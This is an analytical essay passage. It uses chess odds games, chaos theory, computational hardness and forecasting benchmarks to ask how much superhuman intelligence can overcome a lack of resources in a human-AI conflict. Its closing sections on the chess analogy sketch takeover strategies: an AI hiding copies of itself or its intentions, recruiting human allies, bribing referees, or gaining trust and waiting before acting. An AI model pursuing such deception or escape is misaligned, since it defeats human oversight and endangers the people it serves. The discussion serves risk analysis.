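When chess players of very different strength meet, the stronger one often gives "odds" by removing some of their own pieces before the game starts. This makes chess one of the few contests in which we can measure both skill and resources, and see how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. We can't do this for Cortés, because the only measure of his skill is the conquest itself.

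### Ratings and the chance of an upset

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise and fall with a player's results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings can each expect a score of 0.5 per game. A player 400 points behind can expect 1/11, and each further 400 points makes the odds about ten times worse.

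titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used this formula before playing a series of games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. titotal plays online for fun and has an estimated rating of 1100. Stockfish's was 3549, and the best human's was 2853. The gap of 2,449 points gives an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{2449/400}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}300{,}000}$$

The formula is crude for gaps this large. titotal suspected that the real chance was even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

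### An amateur with extra pieces

With Stockfish's queen missing, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten. titotal's plan was to avoid terrible mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so titotal started with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, titotal would have 27 points against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

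When Stockfish played without its two bishops, titotal won two games out of four. When Stockfish played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed another 30 to get a win, a win rate of about 2%. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every game.

The difference in results is surprising, because a rook is nominally worth just one point less than two bishops. But an advantage in resources helps only if its owner can use it in time, and titotal attributes the difference to the rook starting in the corner and doing little until late in the game. The opening was in effect an equal fight against Stockfish, which had usually won back most of the missing material by the time the extra rook could join in.

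Even so, the rook raised titotal's chances from about one in 1.3 million to about one in 50. The queen helped much more. According to the formula, only a player rated about 3,900 could expect to score 90% against Stockfish on equal terms, so the queen was worth roughly 2,800 rating points.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can, and that for any level of intelligence there is some gap in resources too large to overcome. This is certainly true in chess, where a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone. But it is useful for forecasting only if we know roughly how large the gap has to be.

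### What a piece is worth

A handicap is worth more when the players are stronger. As a child, titotal lost many games to a father who played without a queen. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is close to international master level, the title below grandmaster. The knight was worth about 600 points when Kaufman, then rated about 2400, played students rated 1800, and perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds. Children lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one makes little difference.

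In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze made the chess program Stockfish play itself. It could look between 1 and 20 moves deep and start with all its pieces or with one of 20 combinations missing. That gave 420 set-ups, and each played every other one 18 times. Hintze used the results to simulate ten million games and estimate a rating for each set-up.

The simulations confirmed that a missing piece doesn't lower a player's rating by a fixed number of points. However, the set-ups that searched least deeply lost more points than those that searched most deeply, the opposite of what Kaufman would predict. One possible reason is that even Hintze's weakest set-up, rated about 1600, seldom gives a piece away as a child would, so it can make good use of an extra one. The method may also explain part of the result. The first ratings ran from about −2,500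 to 5,000, and Hintze had to rescale them with fitted curves. In the final figures, losing a bishop and a pawn did more harm than losing a rook, which no standard set of piece values explains. Hintze calls the results a well-informed hypothesis and notes that no program plays like a human.

### Playing against a fallible opponent

Stockfish was a poor choice for testing how much a superhuman player can achieve with fewer pieces, because it looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. Someone who chooses at random can't be outguessed, but gains no advantage over an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would beat that opponent, at the risk of losing to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

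Suppose a chess program is a queen down and has two possible moves. A quiet move loses slowly against perfect play and wins 5% of the time against humans. A trap loses at once to the right reply, but humans miss that reply 30% of the time, and the program then wins. A program built to expect perfect replies will choose the quiet move, while one built to expect human replies will set the trap and beat humans six times as often.

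Volunteers have built programs of the second kind from Leela Chess Zero, a free program that evaluates positions with a neural network. At first they only adjusted its settings. Later they trained new networks for particular handicaps, as Kaufman describes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In training, a strong network always plays the side with a missing piece, against a network that imitates humans. It learns how to play with fewer pieces and what mistakes humans tend to make. Training each network took 100,000 to 500,000 games.

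The volunteers also had to change how the program searches. A chess program explores a tree of possible moves and replies. Ordinarily, it concentrates more and more on the best replies it has found, so the longer it searches, the stronger its imagined opponent becomes. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) prevents this by freezing the opponent's choices early. Suppose the program has tried one reply to a move 30 times and another 10 times. From then on, it assumes that the opponent will choose the first reply 75% of the time and the second 25%, even if further search shows that the second ruins its plan.

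Joshi tested both methods with the queen missing, against an opponent of fixed strength. The table shows how often the program won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search did worse with a lot of extra thinking because it relied on false assumptions about the opponent. The same extra thinking helped a lot when those assumptions were more accurate. Joshi reports that the new method also raised the bots' rating against humans online by about 150 Elo points.

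With this method, the program can lose quickly if it underrates its opponent. The version that plays without a queen has to assume that its opponent plays fairly weakly, and Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thought this probably explained its occasional one-move blunders. The bots can also overrate people, and against weaker players they often accept an early draw in a game they could have gone on to win. Much of their success therefore depends on estimating the opponent correctly, which takes judgement as well as calculation.

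Some of the handicapped engines' methods would work against any opponent. One forum user thought they avoided exchanges mainly to confuse humans, but Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, replied that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4 whoever the opponent is. For the same reason, exchanges help the player who is ahead, which is the basis of titotal's plan.

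### The Leela matches

*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) allows a rough comparison of Leela before and after it got a specially trained network. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara easily beat a version with an ordinary network and adjusted settings. Nine months later Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same, lost to a version with the specially trained network. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an even clearer win over the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in slower games. Komodo, an earlier program, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at the same handicap.

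Other results come from forum posts. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports Benjamin's win and, a day later, the heavy defeat of Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) describes the first of the table's two matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura scored only 12.5%, but other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version.

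| Date | Opponent | Leela's missing piece | Time for each human player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2, 2, 6 |
| Autumn 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 6, 7, 1 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1, 5, 2 |
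| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8, 1, 0 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13, 2, 1 |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

Nakamura was surprised that the larger handicap made so little difference. He also drew a very short match of one-minute games in which Leela had no queen.

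In a survey of three-minute games from March and April 2025, a player needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to expect to break even with the queenless Leela bot when it moved first, and 2607 when it moved second. titotal's Lichess rating for fast games was 1200. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would score about one point in 8,000 games when Leela moves first, yet titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish. titotal may have had more time to think, but most of the gap is probably due to the difference between the bots.

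In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat the bot Leela over 30 games of fast chess, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast-chess players, finally won 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

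### Why more time helps the human

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that such fast games prove nothing, because anyone can make silly errors in them. Kaufman accepted that a bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games. Liang's results support this, since he lost six of his ten three-minute games but won one and drew three of his four slower ones.

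The best evidence on slow games comes from a tournament in Jerusalem, where the organisers offered prize money and took precautions against cheating. Leela scored 22 points from 31 games, or 71%, against players with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so the bot performed like a player rated 2321. In three-minute games with the same handicap, it had performed at 2909 against some of the world's best players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* therefore puts the effect of the slower games at about 600 points. The 2321 figure may be a little low or high as a guide to games against adults, since most of the players were between 12 and 23 and probably better than their ratings suggested.

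More time helps the human because Leela wins by making positions complicated until its opponent overlooks something. A good reply usually exists, and a player with more time is more likely to find it. In March 2026 players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot, so an extra second per move added over a minute to the three minutes they started with. Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses fast games to the queenless bot and wins slower ones.

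Time doesn't remove the difference in skill, however. Masters in Jerusalem had an extra rook and at least 90 minutes, and still lost 9 games out of 17. Lichess scores the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's. Everyone who won with the extra rook scored at least 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. The tournament report estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even when Leela starts without one rook, and about 2600 when it starts without one knight.

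### What each side can take from this

Yudkowsky and Soares's side can point out that people badly misjudged what skill could do. titotal's experiment seemed to show that a queen's handicap was enough for an ordinary amateur to win, but a program with better methods soon made it far too little. Strong players were wrong too. The Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports that most games between chess programs end in draws, so by the ordinary measure the programs had little left to gain. But they could still get much better at beating humans from a bad position. A program's failure at a task may therefore show only that it wasn't built for that task, and not that intelligence can't do it.

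Sceptics can point out that resources still mattered a lot. Removing one of the bot's sixteen pieces, a knight, turned a match that would have been hopeless for Benjamin into one he won. The bots also became good at exploiting humans by practising hundreds of thousands of times against imitations based on records of human games. There are no records of wars between humans and machines that could be used to build a realistic opponent.

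The ban on outside help matters too. Correct play wins with an extra rook or queen, so a human who secretly consulted Stockfish would win easily. This supports Barak and Edelman's argument that we should compare an AI with people who have AI tools. It also fits titotal's suggestion that humans working with a weaker but controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one. In chess, though, the user never has reason to suspect that the tool is working against them.

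### Where the comparison breaks down

Chess games show how many extra pieces make up for a given gap in skill, but we can't apply that ratio to a conflict between humans and AI. titotal expects that humans would need far more than a 30% advantage in numbers, because generals have often beaten much larger armies. But humans' advantage could also be far greater than an extra queen, since an AI discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on humans for electricity and computers. One reader added that people regularly beat computer opponents in strategy games even when the computer gets a lot of extra resources, so the ratio varies a great deal even between games.

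Both chess players can see the whole board, but in a real conflict an AI could hide money, copies of itself or its intentions, and people could hide how they were watching it. titotal thinks secrecy favours the more intelligent side. New technology also favours that side, and chess has no equivalent because players can't invent new pieces during a game. If Yudkowsky is right that humans beat stronger animals by inventing new ways to compete, chess leaves out the most important advantage of intelligence.

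Chess pieces also can't change sides, as people in a real conflict can. Most of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan with Cortés were local allies, and an AI might likewise win over people who began as its opponents. But people could persuade other AI systems to help them, or an AI's human allies could abandon it.

In chess, the board and the rules are fixed, and a program gets one move for each of its opponent's, however fast it calculates. Outside chess, a fast machine might act many times before anyone responded. It could also look for ways around the rules, such as bribing the referee.

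Finally, a chess player with fewer pieces still has to start the game and move on every turn. An AI with few resources could instead do useful work, gain people's trust and wait until its position improved. titotal's comparison fits best if people discover the AI early, or if it overrates its chances and attacks too soon, as in titotal's later model of premature attempts.

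## Where better thinking stops helping: prediction, computation and experiment

For some tasks there is a point beyond which better thinking doesn't help, and forecasts about superhuman AI depend partly on how many important tasks are like this. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and every force acting on it. To such a mind nothing, past or future, would be uncertain. If the world worked like that in practice, more intelligence would always bring more foresight.

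Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom above humans, but doesn't think this is obvious, because the amount varies so much from task to task. A fork is perhaps 95% as good as a fork can be, so a brilliant designer could hardly improve it. But people can hold only a few digits in their heads, so anyone could have predicted that calculators would multiply far better than humans. A task can also lack headroom because it is too hard for anyone, and Grace gives the example of predicting the weather much further ahead than we do now.

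### Chaos and the weather

Weather is chaotic, which means that a tiny difference in its present state leads to a completely different state later. Suppose a forecaster's measurements are wrong by a small amount δ, the error grows exponentially at a rate λ, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a. The forecast then lasts for a time

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{a}{\delta}$$

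Because of the logarithm, much better measurements extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every 1.5 days (λ is about 0.46 per day) and the initial error is a hundredth of what the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast lasts about 10 days. Measurements a thousand times better allow about ten more doublings, which adds about 15 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 15. Better reasoning can't remove this limit, because no instrument is perfect and the formula already assumes that the forecaster calculates without mistakes.

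The formula overstates how far ahead real weather can be predicted. Errors in small features, such as individual storm clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. A presentation at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, put the useful range of forecasts at 8.5 days with present measurements and the absolute limit at 13 days. Forecasters would reach that limit by cutting their starting errors to about a tenth of today's, and further cuts would add almost nothing to the range.

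*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges this limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model. Vonich and Hakim made a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Over 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But they needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, its error fell by 21% at most, so part of the adjustment had probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

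AI weather models are also unreliable evidence of how long the atmosphere stays predictable. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this fault to training data that leave out small, fast changes. The study used a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In an AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. Yet its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate than those of a model trained on the full data, because it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up their errors. Leaving out detail can therefore sometimes extend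 the range of a forecast, and the 13-day limit may not be final for large weather patterns.

### Steering what nobody can predict

A good pinball player keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table and corrects its course whenever it comes near a flipper. The player can't predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but only needs to forecast as far as the next correction. In the example above, an error grows by about 60% in a day, so an agent that measured and corrected the system every day could keep it on course for years, even though the agent could never forecast a month ahead. Chaos can even make steering easier, because the effect of a small push grows as fast as a small error does.

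An agent can also prepare without predicting exactly what will happen. People can build a roof without knowing when the next storm will come, and forecasters can say that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day in July.

Steering requires frequent access to the system and good information about it, and it is harder when other people are also making corrections. An AI that hoped to decide an election by planting a single story a year before the vote would have to predict how millions of people would react, whereas one that talked to voters every day could change its approach as it went along. Chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, but salespeople can persuade customers without predicting their every thought. Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range plans therefore apply mostly to plans that the agent can't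 adjust along the way.

### Problems that are too hard for any computer

Some limits remain even when the agent has all the information. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from 2025, argues that they apply to any possible mind. Its examples include finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, and choosing the most valuable set of objects that a bag can carry. These problems are NP-complete, which roughly means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Most experts believe no quick way exists, though nobody has proved it.

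Suppose the best method for a problem with n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. As with weather forecasting, the difficulty grows exponentially, so a huge advantage in computing power only slightly extends what can be done.

However, these results concern the hardest cases and the exact best answer, and people rarely need either. For example, a driver may need a short round trip through several towns. A computer can quickly find the shortest network of roads that connects the towns. This network can't be longer than the shortest round trip, because a round trip with one leg removed still connects every town. A driver who follows each road in the network once in each direction visits every town, returns to the start and travels at most twice the length of the shortest round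 trip. A better method guarantees a trip at most one and a half times as long as the shortest, and ordinary programs usually do much better than that.

If a good approximate answer is easy to find, people with ordinary computers can find it too, and a superhuman AI gains only the last few per cent. Its advantage would be largest on problems where good answers exist but human methods miss them. We can infer little from hardness theory about how common such problems are.

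Some problems resist approximation, and cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. A 128-bit secret key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. But it might instead steal the key, trick someone who knew it or find a mistake in the software. Pebblebed proposes surrounding AI with barriers made of hard problems, but admits it has no worked-out design. Such a barrier could hold against a mind of any intelligence, as long as the people with the keys didn't open it.

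### Improving by thought alone

A machine might also try to become a better forecaster by rewriting its own software. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that this would achieve little without new data or hardware. The argument starts from an equation of Bostrom's, in which intelligence I changes over time at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

O is the effort put into improving the system, and R is the system's resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system puts in proportionally more effort and R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But R might also rise, for example because the system finds the easy improvements first. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly and there is no explosion.

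To find out whether R would rise, Benthall considered an ideal forecaster that follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the forecaster has seen data D. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time, and the forecaster considers the two equally likely. After three heads in a row, the rule gives a 77% chance that the coin is biased. A forecaster that has done this sum correctly can't improve on 77% by thinking harder and needs more data, such as another toss.

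Benthall argues that a forecaster can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy can't go beyond a perfect calculation, and hardware limits speed. Changing the starting assumptions without evidence would be guessing. Data has no such limit, but the forecaster has to get it from the outside world. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion through better software alone is very unlikely and that policy should concentrate on who can collect and store data, but doesn't call the argument decisive.

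Benthall's argument shows that there are limits, but not how far below them present systems are. Weather forecasting provides a test. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that learning to forecast from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it with about forty years of records, and they outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. Better methods made this possible. People invented those methods, but Benthall's argument doesn't rule out a machine inventing the next ones.

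A real forecaster also starts with an incomplete list of hypotheses and can think of one that nobody has considered, as the scientists do in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*. In a game with known rules, a program can produce its own data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Benthall's argument is much stronger where existing data can't distinguish between the remaining theories. It applies less well to an AI that can run experiments or search the internet, and Benthall accepts that how hard it is to get new data depends on the agent's surroundings.

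### Waiting for experiments

Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and a scientist may need the result of one experiment before designing the next.
- There may not be enough data.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow people down or stop them.
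- Physical laws rule some things out, such as travelling faster than light.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives a rough idea of how much delays matter. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose thinking becomes 1,000 times faster. If thinking used to take up 90% of a project's time, the project goes about 9.9 times faster. If it took up 50%, the project goes only about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thought would raise these figures only to 10 and 2.

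The calculation assumes that better thinking leaves the rest of the work unchanged, but a more intelligent team might also choose its experiments better. If the team that spent half its time on experiments now needed only a tenth as many, its project would go about 20 times as fast instead of twice as fast. In slow fields, then, an AI that was good at deciding what to test would be worth far more than one that only thought quickly. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* applies this to AI research, where computing hardware limits the number of experiments but a smarter researcher might learn more from each one. The essay adds that the gains from good decisions multiply, so someone whose plan has half as many steps, and who finishes each step in half the time, needs a quarter of the time overall. It doesn't try to estimate whether superintelligent AI researchers would be three times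 or a thousand times as productive as humans.

Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can do at first, but expects it to get around many of them later. For example, researchers might learn to do with cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or design better instruments and clinical trials. He estimates that biology's most important discoveries could come ten times as fast, based on how scientists have made them in the past. He thinks about one major tool or technique a year accounts for more than half of progress in the field, and that a very small number of people discover most of them, often the same people repeatedly. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

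Slow experiments can't easily explain a delay like that. But ideas look more obvious in hindsight, and successful scientists get more money and better laboratories, which also help them make the next discovery. And getting tools faster would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

These factors wouldn't restrain every AI equally. Amodei assumes an AI that respects the law and doesn't want to hurt anyone. A hostile one could skip the safety trials. It would still have to wait for cells to grow, and it would need laboratories whose staff wouldn't question the work.

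### How much room is left in forecasting

Forecasting tournaments measure how well people and machines predict elections, wars, prices and other events. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in these tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So it is possible to forecast much better than ordinary people do, but the study doesn't show how much improvement is possible beyond the best forecasters.

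ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability.

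However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute has planned a new round. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that AI systems might be copying the market prices they were shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the possibility of copying was worth testing. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with those prices and found that 442 did significantly worse. None demonstrably did better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

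The forecasting site Metaculus has a more recent comparison, with human and bot forecasts made in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
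| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the best ten, so adding copies or competitors is no substitute for using better bots.

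In another Metaculus contest, which ended in September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI had won it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considered language models close to the best humans on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. According to the Hindustan Times report, some companies improve their systems by giving them only the information available before a past event, comparing the forecast with what happened, and running the same question again with different instructions. Human forecasters can't practise this way because they can't forget the outcome. These systems are getting more out of old data, which is further evidence that Benthall's limits were not yet close.

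These results are still compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting. AI and the best humans would perform about equally if those humans were already near the limit of what can be predicted, or if AI were still improving and just now passing them. We can't tell which is true from one season without a clear improvement.

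We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the remaining error better thinking could remove. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. On the 57 market questions that had been settled, the superforecasters averaged 0.083 and the market 0.100. But if an event really has a 90% chance of happening, even an ideal forecaster who says 90% will average 0.09.

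A small improvement can be valuable even close to the ceiling because, as Grace points out, a competitor only needs to be better than its rivals. The Hindustan Times report describes a developer at one AI forecasting company who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. That return was among the best in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical system would earn. Rivals also improve, and prices adjust once enough traders have equally good forecasts.

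An agent seeking power would also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if it took one action rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

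## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about ability and its effects

AI's progress at forecasting was part of a much broader rise in ability. If intelligence brings power, some of that rise should show up in what AI systems get done as well as in their test scores. We can compare the two only roughly, because scores depend on which problems the testers picked. A rise from 5% to 98% doesn't mean a system has become twenty times as able. But we can see whether large gains on tests came with large or small changes in software, paid work, scientific discovery and people's opinions.

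### Where a computer can check the answer

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

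The last score comes from a revised set of problems, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain the gains, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, helps describe how prime numbers are distributed. Yudkowsky's 2007 list of promises that sound absurd for a single technology included a proof of it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians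 confirmed the proof the next day. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI #196*.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's knowledge of some of the mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis may not be an example of Grace's exception, a problem that a machine can solve and no person can, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Mathematicians are still checking that draft.

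The proof has had little practical effect so far. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so they mainly hope the proof will give them new ideas they can use elsewhere, but nobody fully understands it yet.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the system completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, mostly on software tasks. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

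METR doesn't know exactly how long people need for each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of up to 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. At the rate of growth METR reports, an error of that size moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

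A more important problem is that test tasks are tidier than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged in its earlier tasks: a computer scores the result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely short, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, on which AI did worse. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

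Developers can train a model on mathematics and programming by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up mainly in those two fields and may not have sped up as much on other tasks. OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are similarly uneven.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
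| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |

A model that was much better at mathematics was hardly any better at the life sciences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected this kind of unevenness.

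Breaking into a computer network is another task with a clear result. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. However, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no person or AI responded to the attack, and a set-up error gave the models more access than intended.

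### From code to finished work

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Before a company can release software, people have to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works with the rest of the software. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that maintainers would refuse about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark. Releases are an imperfect measure, however, because each one may now contain more improvements than before.

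There is a similar gap in security. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that public discoveries of software flaws had risen sharply by August 2026. But AI tools have found far more flaws than people have fixed, because a maintainer has to confirm each report and write a patch, and users then have to install it. Attackers don't have to wait for these steps, so the delays limit the benefits of AI more than the harm it could do.

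The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) took jobs that freelancers had done for pay, gave AI agents the same instructions, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best score rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 41.3% by November 2026.

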